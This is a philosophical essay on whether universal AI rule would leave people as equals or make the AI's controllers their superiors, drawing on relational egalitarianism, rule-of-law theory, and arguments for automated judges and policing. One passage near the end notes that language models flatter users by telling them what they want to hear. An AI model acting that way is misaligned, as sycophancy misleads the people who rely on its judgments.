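# Whether equal subjection to AI rule would leave people equal, or make the AI's controllers their superiors

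## What relational equality is and the question AI rule raises

Relational equality, also called social equality, is the ideal of a society whose members deal with one another as equals, so that nobody ranks above or below anybody else. Political philosophers have worked on it mostly since the late 1990s, as a rival or a companion to the older idea that equality means equal shares. They use it to explain what is wrong with slavery, caste and unaccountable government.

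AI rule, meaning any arrangement in which an AI system makes and applies binding decisions for everyone, would be a strange case for this ideal. Full AI rule is hypothetical, but parts of it are familiar. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) mentions red-light cameras that issue traffic tickets and algorithms that can make bail and parole decisions. If one AI system governed all humans alike, no human would seem to rule another, and people might then be equals. But somebody built the system and somebody may still be able to change it, so it might only hide the real rulers.

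### Equal shares and equal standing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) divides contemporary egalitarians into two camps. Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal shares of some good, but disagree about which good (resources, welfare, opportunities, capabilities). Relational egalitarians want communities whose members stand as equals, without hierarchy, exploitation or marginalization.

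Either of the two ideals can be met without the other. A master could give a slave the same income, food and doctor that he has himself, and their shares would be equal even though he still owned the slave. Two neighbours with very different savings may treat each other as equals all their lives, provided the money buys neither of them any deference.

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is the best-known modern statement of the relational view. In it, she criticized "luck egalitarianism", the position that justice should compensate people for undeserved bad luck such as illness or little natural talent. Anderson thought its defenders had lost touch with what egalitarian movements fight for. Gay and lesbian people wanted to appear in public as who they are, without shame or fear of violence. Disabled people objected to public spaces that shut them out and to stereotypes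 of them as incompetent. Larger payments would not have met either demand. Anderson also argued that a state that compensates people for inferior talents must first certify them as inferior, which insults the people it means to help. She thought egalitarians should aim to end oppression and build a community in which people stand in relations of equality.

Samuel Scheffler (2014), in *The Practice of Equality*, likewise took equality to be an ideal that governs certain relationships between people, and denied that this is merely the distributive view in another form. His denial is not obviously right, since one could treat power and esteem as two more goods to distribute. Daniel Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, considers it an open question whether the relational view can be restated this way and whether doing so would be useful. Carina Fourie, Schuppert and Wallimann-Helmer,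 introducing the 2014 collection *Social Equality*, report that relational egalitarians readily grant that their ideal has consequences for how goods are distributed.

Still, the difference in emphasis matters for AI rule. Someone who cares only about shares would be satisfied with an AI that gave everybody the same, but a relational egalitarian would also want to know who has power over whom.

### What makes one person another's inferior

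"Standing over" is a metaphor, and the ideal stays vague until the metaphor is explained. Niko Kolodny's *The Pecking Order* (2023) explains it at book length. James Wilson (2024), in a review of the same title, judged Kolodny's account the most systematic so far.

Kolodny starts from a familiar suspicion of the state. Many people would feel that a state's power calls for some special justification even if the state met everyone's needs and used force only where force was justified. Unmet needs and violated rights cannot explain why, so Kolodny appeals to hierarchy. The state has vast and inescapable power over its subjects, and yet it is, in a line that Sharp quotes, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". On this account, the subjects have a claim against being the inferiors of those people.

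Kolodny calls this a relation of inferiority and sets three conditions for it. First, the parties must have a genuine relationship, which Elena Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, explains as either some interaction or membership of a common society. A medieval French peasant and the emperor of China had neither, so the peasant was not the emperor's inferior. Second, one party must be identifiably ranked above the other. Third, both parties must be natural persons, meaning individual human beings rather than bodies such as states or firms.

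The puzzle about AI depends on this natural-person condition. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, reports that Kolodny derives it partly from the ranking condition, on the grounds that ranking an individual below a collective would be "a kind of category mistake". Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, repeats that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors, and adds little support beyond saying that this seems plausible in itself. It does seem plausible for firms and states. A cleaner may well rank below the manager, but asking whether the cleaner ranks below the firm is a bit like asking whether a footballer ranks below the team. An AI, however, is not a group of people, so the reason it is odd to rank a person against a collective may not apply to a machine that gives orders. Applying the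 condition to AI therefore requires a further argument.

Inferiority itself comes in three forms. The most obvious is another person's power over you, and its extreme is bondage. (Kolodny pairs power with authority, by which he means power that habit has made routine.)

A person can also have greater power than you by having more power over the other members of a group you both belong to than you have over them. Kolodny gives the example of a society in which private drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never black ones. White hitchhikers can get rides from these drivers and black hitchhikers cannot, even though white hitchhikers may have no power over black ones and a driver who passes someone by has not interfered with that person's choices. Caste is the extreme case. A low-caste person may have no single master, but each member of the higher caste individually counts as a superior.

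The remaining form is greater unmerited regard, which means receiving more respect, courtesy, or willingness from others to serve one's interests, for no good reason. Suppose the law punishes and condemns assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, but both penalties deter equally well. The difference gives nobody more power or safety, but Kolodny still counts it as an objectionable distinction in status.

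On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, an imbalance of power makes the weaker party inferior only if the stronger party uses the power or endorses having it, or the weaker party submits. This condition will matter for AI companies that hold great power but do not use it. Icardi illustrates it with a stock example, a gentle giant who could overpower a whole village but does not want to, and goes to live alone on a nearby hill. On Kolodny's view, the villagers are not the giant's inferiors.

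Many would say that they are still dominated. Domination is subjection to an agent able to interfere in one's choices at will, whether or not it does. It is the central complaint of the republican tradition from ancient Rome to Pettit. Unlike inferiority, domination does not require a natural person in the higher position.

### When unequal power does little harm

Kolodny does not object to every imbalance. Clients take instructions from their lawyers and pupils from their teachers, and few feel degraded by it. He explains this by "tempering factors", features of a relationship that make an imbalance less objectionable or entirely harmless. In the list below, the flight attendant and teacher examples come from Icardi; the others are similar everyday examples.

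- The imbalance is brief. A motorist whose car breaks down depends for ten minutes on a stranger with a phone.
- It holds only in one setting. A flight attendant can order passengers about, but only on board.
- It covers only certain matters. A teacher can set homework and cannot choose a pupil's religion.
- The weaker party can easily leave. A singer who dislikes the conductor of an amateur choir can stop going.
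- The parties are equals in some other relationship. One old friend chairs the committee on which the other sits.
- The parties regulate the imbalance on equal terms. Flatmates agree on a cleaning rota together, and one of them then enforces it.

AI rule over every human being would lack nearly all of this. It would last indefinitely and reach into every setting, and people would have nowhere to go to escape it. The same is more or less true of states, which is why Kolodny has a second set of factors for them. A traffic warden's job, for example, exists to keep the streets clear, not because the warden deserves higher status. The warden has no more discretion than that purpose requires, and works for a town council that the residents elect with one vote each.

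That last feature is an instance of equal influence, the condition that everyone subject to a power has the same opportunity to influence how it is used. Sharp cites Kolodny's fuller wording, which requires "informed, autonomous influence", so a vote cast in ignorance or under manipulation would not be enough. Sharp also considers the objection that a million bondsmen who elect their next master are still bondsmen. He answers on Kolodny's behalf that equal influence works only if it continues throughout the relationship, with regular elections, and is combined with the other factors, such as narrow discretion.

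### The argument that AI rule makes nobody inferior

Luise Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, describes the basic problem of political authority as one of reconciling people's liberty and moral equality with the fact that some rule over others. AI rule seems to remove the fact. Put together with Kolodny's conditions, the thought becomes an argument:

1. A person can be inferior only to another natural person.
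2. An AI is not a natural person.
3. Under AI rule, only the AI rules.
4. So AI rule makes nobody anyone's inferior.

Sparks and Jayaram come close to this when they write, citing earlier work by Kolodny, that there is "no question of automated systems being our social superiors". But they defend only what they call rule by automation, in which machines replace human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law, while people still make the law. They also set aside highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, which they consider remote from their concerns. An AI that both writes and applies the rules is well outside what they defend.

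The argument has a gap between premise 3 and the conclusion, because "rules" in premise 3 covers only power over people and not the other two forms of inferiority. An AI could punish attacks on one group more harshly than attacks on another, and the favoured group would then receive unmerited regard even though none of its members ruled anybody. Existing differences in wealth and esteem could also survive the change of ruler. A defender of the argument can close part of the gap by stipulating that the AI's rules are impartial, and can restrict the conclusion to inferiority that comes from being ruled. But the people who run the AI might still end up with more influence over third parties, or more deference, than everyone else, and impartial rules would not obviously prevent that.

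Those who think AI rule leaves everyone equal accept all three premises, while those who think the AI's controllers become everyone's superiors deny premise 3. A "controller" here is any person with special power over the ruling AI, whether a developer, an owner, an operator, or a specifier (someone who decides what values the AI gets). Those who deny premise 3 hold that controllers rule through the AI, much as a king rules through soldiers. They rely on premise 1, because their complaint is that there are natural persons at the top.

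A third group thinks the wrong lies in the relation between people and the AI itself, so its objections concern premise 1. Some may reject the premise and say that a machine can be a superior. Others can accept that inferiority requires two humans but reply that an AI can still dominate people, and that this is bad enough. For them, the argument might be sound and still fail to show that AI rule is acceptable.

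Premise 2 is the safest of the three. An AI is not an individual human being, however capable it becomes. Someone who thinks some AI deserves to count as a person is disputing the word "natural" in premise 1 rather than premise 2.

### Four versions of the same AI

Premise 3 is more plausible in some cases than in others. To compare them, we can imagine one AI that issues and applies binding rules for every human being, and vary what people can do to it.

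- Case 1: a company can retrain the AI at will, and is exempt from its rules.
- Case 2: the company can retrain the AI at will, but must obey the rules like everyone else.
- Case 3: the company set the AI's values and then lost all means of changing them.
- Case 4: all adults chose the AI's values by equal vote, and a company trained the AI to have them.

If premise 1 is true, neither a company nor an AI can be anyone's superior. "The company" therefore has to mean the directors, owners and engineers who decide what it does, and it may be hard to say which of them do.

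Premise 3 looks plainly false in Case 1. The people behind the company have power over everyone else and are also exempt from the rules. Case 2 removes only the exemption, so they have to follow the rules but can still have them rewritten by next week. Anyone who finds Case 2 nearly as bad as Case 1 must think that the power to change the rules is most of what makes Case 1 bad.

In Case 3, the company set the AI's values at the start (authorship) but has no continuing ability to instruct, retrain, override or switch off the AI (operational control). The two usually go together. The company's people are in a weaker position than the gentle giant, who could always come back down the hill, yet everyone on Earth lives by values the company's people picked.

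Case 4 spreads the authorship over everybody, but that may not be enough to make them equals. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Sean Ingham (2021) imagines a slave whose owner has died, leaving a will that lets the slave choose the next owner from a list of candidates. The slave is still a slave after choosing. A client who hires an attorney also hands power to somebody else, but loses no standing, and could have hired nobody. Whether the voters in Case 4 are more like the client or the slave depends partly on whether they can vote again. It also depends on whether the company kept the means to retrain the AI after the vote, because if it did, the people behind the company hold the same power as in Case 2.

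## The ideal of government by laws rather than by people

People have long wanted to escape one another's rule, and their usual answer has been law. If everybody, including officials, obeys the same settled rules, nobody has to submit to anyone else's wishes. Lawyers call this ideal the rule of law and contrast it with "the rule of men". The case for impersonal rule by an AI takes much of its appeal from this ideal. An obvious worry about the rule of law is that people write and enforce the laws, and the case for AI rule faces the same worry.

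### From Aristotle to Hayek

In *Politics*, Aristotle reports an argument that absolute monarchy is unnatural in a city of equals. Equals have the same natural right and worth, so each should rule and obey in turn, and taking turns requires a law to settle the order. Even if some individuals would govern better than others, the city should make them only "guardians and ministers of the law". People have appetites, and on this argument passion "perverts the minds of rulers, even when they are the best of men", whereas law is "reason unaffected by desire".

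An opponent might reply that a sick man needs a doctor and not a medical textbook. Aristotle's answer is that doctors have no reason to depart from the rules of medicine out of friendship, while magistrates do many things from spite and partiality. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would rather have the book. This is quite a modest case for law. The book may well be worse medicine, but nobody can bribe it. (The equals Aristotle had in mind were free male citizens, and elsewhere in the same work he defends slavery.)

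The English republican James Harrington, in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), defined government, properly understood, as "the empire of laws, and not of men". Thomas Hobbes had denied that a citizen of Lucca, a small Italian republic, was any freer than a subject of the sultan in Constantinople, since both had to obey. Harrington thought this was a play on words. Nobody has immunity *from* the laws, but people can differ greatly in their immunity *by* the laws, meaning the protection the laws give them. The greatest Turkish pasha kept his estate and his head only as long as the sultan pleased, while the humblest landowner in Lucca answered only to the law.

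Harrington's phrase reached America, where John Adams used it in *The Constitution of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1780). The constitution forbade legislators, executive officers and judges to do one another's work, "to the end it may be a government of laws, and not of men". Under that arrangement, the people who write a rule do not decide whom to apply it to.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau tried to explain why obeying a law should feel different from obeying a person. In *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, he distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature, from dependence on people, which comes from society. Drought may ruin a farmer, but it does not humble him before anybody, and Rousseau thought that dependence on things neither takes away freedom nor breeds vice. Dependence on people, in his view, breeds every vice and corrupts the master along with the slave. His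 remedy was to put law in the place of individuals and back it with more force than any individual has. If human laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, he argued, dependence on people would become dependence on things again.

Rousseau applied the same idea to children. A child will accept being told that there is none left, unless he suspects a lie, but he will fight a refusal that comes from somebody's will. The tutor should therefore give no orders and let the child run into physical obstacles. But the tutor arranges those obstacles, as Rousseau openly admitted. He wrote that the pupil should always believe he is the master while the tutor really is, because no subjection is so complete as one that looks like freedom. This admission is awkward for anyone who wants to use the distinction in politics, because a child stopped by a locked door is still subject to the will of the person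 who locked it.

In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek based a theory of freedom on a similar contrast. He argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people who obey general, abstract rules, laid down without regard to any particular person, are not subject to another's will and are therefore free. The lawmaker does not know whom the rule will affect, and the judge who applies it has no choice about the result. *The Rule of Law, Science Fiction and Fears of Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2022) traces Hayek's view to the fear of totalitarian control around the Second World War. Burgess summarizes the view as holding that predictable rules let individuals plan around what the government will do and so avoid coercion. For example, someone who knows that a street closes at six can take another one without asking anyone's permission.

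In *Rule of Law*, Bernstein quotes Hayek as concluding from this that any policy aimed at a substantive ideal of distributive justice must destroy the rule of law. Bernstein also reports a suspicion among socialists and radical democrats that the whole ideal is a legal veneer for capitalism, since rules that ignore differences in people's circumstances tend to leave those differences in place.

### Three requirements and the hierarchies they prevent

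Hayek was concerned with freedom, but a person might be safe from everybody's whims and still rank below other people. A relational egalitarian therefore needs a further argument that the rule of law makes people equals. The legal scholar Paul Gowder gives one in *Resisting the Rule of Men* (2018). He defines personal rule as a condition in which those who use the state's power owe no reasons to the people they use it on, and he proposes three requirements to counter it: regularity, publicity and generality.

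Regularity means that officials use force only in ways that rules set in advance allow. Without it, officials order people around "because I've got the gun and you don't", as Gowder puts it, and every official is the superior of every citizen he meets.

Publicity means that people can find out the rules and appeal to them. A state could follow a detailed rulebook exactly but keep it secret. Its officials would not be acting on whim, but citizens could not know this or use the rules to challenge a decision. Publicity therefore prevents a hierarchy between those who know the rules and those who have to take their word for what the rules are.

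Generality means that the law treats everyone under it as equals. It prevents a hierarchy among citizens, in which whites, men or aristocrats use the state to keep their position. Gowder thinks this use of the state is the same kind of wrong as a policeman kicking down doors without a warrant. In both cases, some people have taken for themselves a power that should belong to everybody.

Generality is by far the most controversial of the three, as Gowder acknowledges. Many legal theorists accept only a thin version of it, on which a law must be in general terms and contain no proper names. Against this version, Gowder imagines a statute that subjects Paul Gowder, by name, to a wealth tax of 100 percent from next month. The statute would satisfy regularity and publicity, since officials would be acting under an established rule and he could go to court if they also took his wife's property.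 Yet almost everyone would call it expropriation, which the ban on proper names is meant to prevent. Gowder then considers the same tax imposed on all black people. He sees no principled difference between arbitrarily picking on one person and arbitrarily picking on a group, so anyone who rejects the first law for lacking generality should reject the second for the same reason.

A critic could reply that both taxes are unjust, but that not every injustice is a failure of the rule of law. That may be right about the term "rule of law", but it makes little difference to who ranks above whom, because the critic would still have to admit that regularity and publicity alone do not prevent legal caste. Gowder's example is feudalism, in which lords and serfs can both follow the rules scrupulously while the serfs remain tied to the land.

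Whether a law is general depends on more than its text. Gowder (2016), in *Generality and hierarchy*, discusses the literacy tests that Southern states used to keep black citizens from voting, and supposes, contrary to fact, that officials applied them fairly to everyone. There are respectable arguments for such a test, and John Stuart Mill favoured an educational qualification for voters, but only one within everybody's reach. The Southern states had denied schooling to slaves and gave their descendants inferior schooling. People whom the state had kept from learning to read could understand the test only as a declaration that they were unfit to vote, and not as holding them to a duty they had neglected.

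Gowder contrasts the literacy tests with the law that forbids blind people to drive. Blindness is bad luck, whereas society had imposed the illiteracy and then penalized its victims for it. He concludes that the state could comply with generality either by repealing the tests or by giving black citizens a decent education.

He uses vagrancy laws to show that even a general rule gives officials the personal power that regularity was meant to take away, if some people cannot help breaking it. A ban on sleeping in the street applies to rich and poor alike, but a homeless person has to sleep somewhere and so breaks it every night. Any passing policeman can then move that person on or make an arrest, as he likes.

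### Whether people still rule behind the law

Hobbes thought the ideal was mistaken, and dangerous because it encouraged subjects to call their rulers tyrants and rebel. In a passage that Harrington quotes, Hobbes asks who could believe that the law can hurt anyone, when it is only "words and paper, without the hands and swords of men". In his view, people obey because they fear other people, and talk of laws ruling overlooks the people who enforce them.

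Harrington replied with a joke about artillery. He granted that a magistrate is to the law what a gunner is to his cannon. But a cannon is only cold iron without someone to fire it, so by Hobbes's reasoning a whole army that retreats from a cannon is afraid of one man. The army fears the man only because he has the cannon, and a judge likewise has authority only because he has the law behind him.

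The joke shows that the law matters as well as the people who enforce it, but not that those people will stick to the law. Harrington's better point is that force needs support too. An army, he wrote, is a beast with a great belly, and whoever commands it must be able to feed it. The sovereign therefore depends on many other people doing their part, and what they are willing to do may depend on rules. A tax inspector who invents a tax will not collect much if the bailiffs and the courts act only on lawful assessments. Each official is then bound by the law because the others are. This protection fails if they all abandon the law together. If machines applied the law automatically, the sovereign would need fewer of these people, though somebody would still look after the machines.

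Hobbes also held that the power to make laws includes the power to explain them, and this is harder to answer. If a rule can mean several things, whoever has the last word on its meaning seems to be the real ruler. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined how much choice interpreters have. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. General words have a settled core of meaning and an uncertain edge, where a judge has to choose.

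Hart rejected both the idea that rules decide every case and the idea that they decide none. Most cases fall within the core, and a judge who let a lorry through the park gates would be wrong. Hayek's claim that the judge has no choice about the result is therefore too strong, but it is still defensible to say that the law leaves judges a choice only in a minority of cases.

Aristotle allowed for some of this. He wrote that law cannot cover every detail, so it trains officials to settle what it leaves open to the best of their judgment, and lets them amend it as experience suggests. He added that there should be many judges rather than one. This fits Kolodny's view that an official with no more discretion than the job requires need not be anyone's superior. A park keeper who has to decide whether the rule covers a toy car does not become the neighbours' superior by doing so.

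### Law as an instrument of the powerful

Discretion matters less when the rule itself is the problem. Rulers can pass, publish and faithfully enforce laws in order to keep other people down. This is usually called "rule by law", as opposed to the rule of law. Harrington wrote that where one man or a few families make the laws in their own interest, the result is "the empire of men, and not of laws".

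Nazi Germany is the standard example. Bernstein discusses Gustav Radbruch, a minister of justice in the Weimar Republic, who argued in 1946 that an unjust statute normally remains valid because people need legal certainty, but that in extreme cases, where its makers deliberately betray equality, it is not law at all. Bernstein is sympathetic but thinks Radbruch draws the line in the wrong place. Governments break the principle of equal treatment whenever they disqualify people by race, sex or class, and otherwise lawful states have done so for much of their history. Radbruch did not want to void all of those laws, so he needed some measure of how much injustice is too much, and the principle of equal treatment does not provide one.

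Nazi Germany is also an imperfect example of rule by law, because the regime relied on secret orders and retroactive laws. In July 1934, for example, it legalized a wave of political murders after committing them. Much of what was wrong with the regime was therefore ordinary lawlessness. A state that oppressed people while strictly following its own laws would be a better test of rule by law.

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett argues that people suffer domination to the extent that they depend on someone who has arbitrary power over them. He counts power as arbitrary when it is not constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. This definition doesn't depend on whether the rules are good or who wrote them, so fixed public rules reduce domination even when the powerful wrote them for their own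 benefit. A serf who owes his lord three days' work a week, and can hold him to that limit, is better off than one who owes whatever the lord demands. Lovett accepts that such rules may still be unjust, but he treats injustice as a separate complaint from domination.

We can test this on a caste system that officials administer with perfect consistency. Suppose the law assigns each person at birth to a high or a low caste. Low-caste people may hold only certain jobs, must use separate wells and must step off the road when a high-caste person passes. The government publishes these rules, and judges never take bribes or make exceptions. A high-caste person who demands more than the law allows goes to prison.

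Lovett is right that this is a real improvement on the same system without the law. Low-caste people would know exactly what they could and could not do, so they could plan their lives. They would not need to flatter their neighbours or fear a neighbour's bad mood. The one loss would be that a kind-hearted judge could no longer spare people by ignoring the law.

But even when the law is administered perfectly, the low-caste person still steps off the road. On Kolodny's account, this is unmerited regard, so members of the high caste remain superiors however predictable they have become. On Gowder's account, the law is regular and public but not general, and low-caste people can see it as justified only if they come to believe that they deserve their place.

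Even the gain in freedom depends on who can change the code. If a council of high-caste people can rewrite it at will, the low caste is at the council's mercy, which is domination by Lovett's own definition unless known rules bind the council too. His reply therefore works best when the powerful have limited their own power. If nobody can change the code, domination in his sense may disappear, but the low caste would still rank below the high caste, with no prospect of change. Fixed rules can therefore end domination as Lovett understands it without ending inferiority, so a relational egalitarian has to ask for more than fixed rules.

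### What the ideal requires of lawmakers

Harrington asked how a commonwealth can be an empire of laws if "they that make the laws in commonwealths are but men". He answered with the example of two girls sharing a cake. One cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the first cuts evenly out of self-interest. Harrington thought a single council that both cut and chose would "scramble" for the cake, so he wanted a senate of the wiser citizens to debate and propose laws, and a larger assembly, representing the whole people, to accept or reject them. Magistrates would carry out the laws and answer to the people for doing so as the law required.

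The device works for the girls because both of them eat the cake, but senators might propose laws whose burdens never fall on them. Senators also decide what the assembly votes on, which gives them much more influence than an ordinary citizen has. Lawmakers therefore have to be subject to the laws they make, as Aristotle's equals were when they took turns ruling and obeying. The English jurist A. V. Dicey, whom Burgess quotes, wanted every man, "whatever be his rank or condition", to be subject to the ordinary law and the ordinary courts.

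Harrington also thought that procedures were not enough. He wrote that a man who lacks bread becomes the servant of whoever feeds him, and that anyone who could feed a whole people would rule it. He thought that power follows the ownership of land, and that a commonwealth could last only if no small group owned most of the land. His general point holds even if land is not the key to power, because equal votes on the laws are worth little to people whose living depends on how they vote.

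The Massachusetts constitution is more specific about lawmakers. In the preamble, Adams made it the people's duty to provide for "an equitable mode of making laws" as well as for their impartial interpretation and faithful execution. Several articles bar legislators from punishing acts that were legal when committed and from declaring anyone guilty of treason or felony, which would be a way of passing a law against one person. All officials, including legislators, are accountable to the people "at all times". The people may at fixed periods return them to private life, where they would have to obey their own laws, and may change the government entirely when the people's safety and happiness require it.

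This last right is in tension with Rousseau's wish for laws as inflexible as nature. Unchangeable laws protect people from the whims of later officials, but they also preserve the original lawmakers' mistakes. The same problem arises with any lawgiver who writes a code and then leaves. Adams kept the laws stable enough to bind officials but let the people change them. This seems better for equality, provided that "the people" includes everyone who has to obey.

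The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 set up a government of laws, but it did not make people equal. Only men with property could vote for the state senate, and districts that paid more tax elected more senators. Women and poor men were therefore governed by laws that other people made.

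## The case that AI rule leaves everyone equal

Even if all citizens had an equal say in making the laws, somebody would still have to apply them. Every police officer, judge or benefits clerk has some choice about how to treat the person in front of them. The case for AI rule starts with the argument that if machines took over these officials' work, people would no longer depend on an official's goodwill when the state enforces its laws.

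### D'Amato's computer judge

The idea goes back to *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, in which the law professor Anthony D'Amato (1977) used an imaginary computer to test whether people could have "the rule of law rather than the rule of persons". He assumed, for the sake of argument, that legal theorists had found a way to decide every case from existing law, and that a computer using it would leave no room for discretion.

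Researchers would read a jurisdiction's past cases and enter the relevant facts and the winner of each into a computer. When a new dispute arose, the lawyers would type in its facts, and the computer would run a multiple regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each fact goes with a win for one side. The resulting number would be above zero if the law favours the plaintiff and below zero if it favours the defendant. Numbers nearer zero would indicate closer cases, and D'Amato suggested that a higher court could review every result between -0.05 and 0.05. People would still have to establish the facts, for example through a jury.

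D'Amato then asked what society would lose if a computer replaced the judge's judgment. Suppose a judge unconsciously favours litigants who behave deferentially. Nobody would want to preserve that bias, and D'Amato thought the computer would lack it unless somebody programmed it in. The same facts would bring the same result, whatever the parties' race, wealth or manners.

One drawback he saw was that the common law would stop developing, because the computer would decide each new case as judges had decided similar ones. A legislature could still reprogram it by statute. He wanted to begin with procedural questions, such as which state's law governs a car accident, on which he thought most people would prefer a cheap, quick decision to a right one.

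The computer's impartiality is less secure than D'Amato supposed. If the judges in the old cases had favoured well-dressed litigants, most of whom owned property, a regression that included property ownership would find that owners tend to win, even though nobody had entered any data about clothes. D'Amato saw a version of this danger, and wanted researchers to leave out the parties' names in case the computer found that people with names of a certain length usually win. But the computer is then only as impartial as the people who choose its facts, and he simply expected a team appointed by the legislature to choose them fairly.

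### Replacing the official

Sparks and Jayaram cite D'Amato for the view that automation achieves the rule of law more completely. They add an argument about relations between officials and citizens, starting from a disagreement with Pettit.

Pettit thinks officials can have discretion without dominating anybody under four conditions. Citizens must be able to contest decisions and have abuses punished. They must have good reason, by local standards, to trust the official. They must have equal influence over the laws that constrain the official, and those laws must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Someone who does badly out of a decision made under these conditions has had "tough luck", in Pettit's phrase, and need not suspect a hostile will behind it.

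Sparks and Jayaram test this on police searches. American police may stop and frisk a person on "reasonable suspicion". Suppose all citizens had an equal say in adopting this standard, for reasons all could accept, and anyone can complain after a search. The standard is vague, so whoever hears the complaint will often defer to the officer's view of what was suspicious.

If two men walk past an officer with their hands in their pockets, the officer may search one and ignore the other. A reviewer is unlikely to overrule the search, but would not have objected if the officer had let both men go. Whether the first man was searched therefore depended on the officer's choice. Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who has gone through such a search will agree that this is domination, even if the officer meant well. They quote Justice Douglas, who dissented when the Supreme Court allowed these searches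 in 1968. He feared a regime in which police could pick a man up "whenever they do not like the cut of his jib".

A defender of Pettit could say that the example does not meet his conditions, since a complaint that nearly always fails gives people little power to contest anything. That may be right, but it also shows how hard the conditions are to meet. Sparks and Jayaram make this practical point when they say that governments have great trouble making police officers trustworthy, even if discretion could be harmless in theory.

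Pettit might also say that officials' discretion is unavoidable, because without officials to enforce the law, citizens could dominate one another freely, which would be worse. Sparks and Jayaram answer that a machine can apply the law instead. They think it could work much like a loan system, which compares an applicant's details with a standard of creditworthiness and returns a decision.

Proponents argue that an AI system has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anybody in Pettit's sense. It leaves no room for discretion, so people can predict its decisions if its rules are public. Nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. When a machine decides their cases, citizens have less reason to fear the officials they meet.

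The same features help AI rule meet Gowder's requirements for a rule of law among equals. A badly designed machine may interpret a law unreasonably, but Sparks and Jayaram argue that it will never do so in bad faith, because it has no ends of its own. Its designers can also restrict it to considering an approved list of factors, which nobody can do with a police officer.

In the case of the two men in the street, suppose the legislature publishes a list of what counts as suspicious and how much weight each item has. A camera system compares passers-by with the list, and officers may search only the people it selects. The two men now get the same treatment. Neither would gain by being meek, because the officer has no favour to grant.

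But some discretion could survive. If the officer has to report the facts, such as that a man looked nervous, the officer still has a large say in who gets searched. Someone must also define "reasonable suspicion" exactly before a machine can apply it, for instance by deciding how nervous a person must look to be searched. Whoever writes the definition has some power over every passer-by, though they cannot single one out.

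The claim that AI cannot be flattered is clearly true of a red-light camera, but a well-worded plea might sway a language model. Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers, and they often tell users what they seem to want to hear. The argument therefore fits simple systems better than it fits the more capable ones that could replace a judge.

### Equal influence by lottery

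Sparks and Jayaram also take an argument from Kolodny about influence over decisions, and this one is easier to extend to AI rule. As they report him, Kolodny distinguishes two kinds of procedure that give people equal influence over the laws. A "positive" procedure, such as an election, gives everyone some influence, in equal amounts. A "merely equal" procedure only has to give nobody more influence than anyone else, so a lottery qualifies because it gives nobody any. When a state drafts soldiers by lot, for example, no family can influence who is chosen, however rich it is.

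Merely equal procedures, such as lotteries, are harder to capture because they give nobody any influence to build on. In an election, some people may find ways to get more than their share of influence, for example by buying newspapers or paying for campaigns. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that there is generally a reason to prefer merely equal procedures, though a lottery may suit a military draft while a vote may be the best way to choose an executive. They read Kolodny's favourable remarks about laws inherited from the dead in the same way.

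Some lotteries do give people influence. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn vote settles the matter. With a million voters, each has an equal, one-in-a-million chance of deciding for everybody, but one voter still ends up deciding. Randomly picking one citizen to write an AI's values would be like lottery voting. Defenders of AI rule need something closer to the draft lottery, in which nobody decides who goes to war.

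Suppose an AI makes a decision impartially and no human can affect the result. Everyone has the same influence over it, which is none, as in a draft lottery. The AI has an advantage over the lottery because its decision can depend on relevant facts. The lottery is as likely to pick a man with asthma as an athlete, unless somebody exempts him first. An AI could take his health into account without giving him or anyone else a say.

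The argument that AI rule leaves everyone equal works only if nobody has rigged the AI. People can check that less easily than they can check a lottery, where they can watch the balls go into the drum.

The result also has to be impartial. In his 2025 replies to critics, Kolodny considers a case in which people are equally powerless to influence the frameworks they live under, but those frameworks give some of them greater power, authority or unmerited regard. He concludes that the others still have a complaint against inferiority. For example, if a random draft put only poor men's names in the drum, nobody could influence the draw, but the law would still treat poor men as more expendable than rich ones.

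### Whether the machine carries out its makers' will

Sparks and Jayaram consider an obvious objection, that automated systems may be "just tools of human power", which pass on the wills of the people who design or install them. If officials can set up a system however they like, its decisions are really theirs.

In their first reply, they accept this for the sake of argument but say it is still better to live under decisions that officials made in advance and in general terms than under ones they make case by case. They compare this with rule by law, and borrow Lovett's point that subordinates then at least know where they stand. A designer with a grudge against the man with his hands in his pockets would have to write a rule that applies to him, and it would probably also apply to thousands of other people, perhaps including the designer's friends.

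This reply shows that automated rule is better than personal rule by the same people. It does not show that the designers are everyone else's equals, since consistent judges did not make the two castes equal in the lawful caste system discussed earlier. The reply also depends on the designers leaving the system alone between cases. If they can adjust it whenever they like, each decision stands only because they have not yet changed the system.

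Sparks and Jayaram accept that many republicans would want more than this. Their second reply is that citizens can control the makers, and it follows Pettit's account of how a law can be more than the will of the legislators who passed it. Pettit requires more than equal votes in competitive elections. A majority could use its votes to dominate a minority, so individuals and groups must also be able to contest decisions. Representatives also bargain with one another and can strike deals that do not reflect the electorate's overall priorities, so Pettit would require them to rely only on reasons that every citizen can accept.

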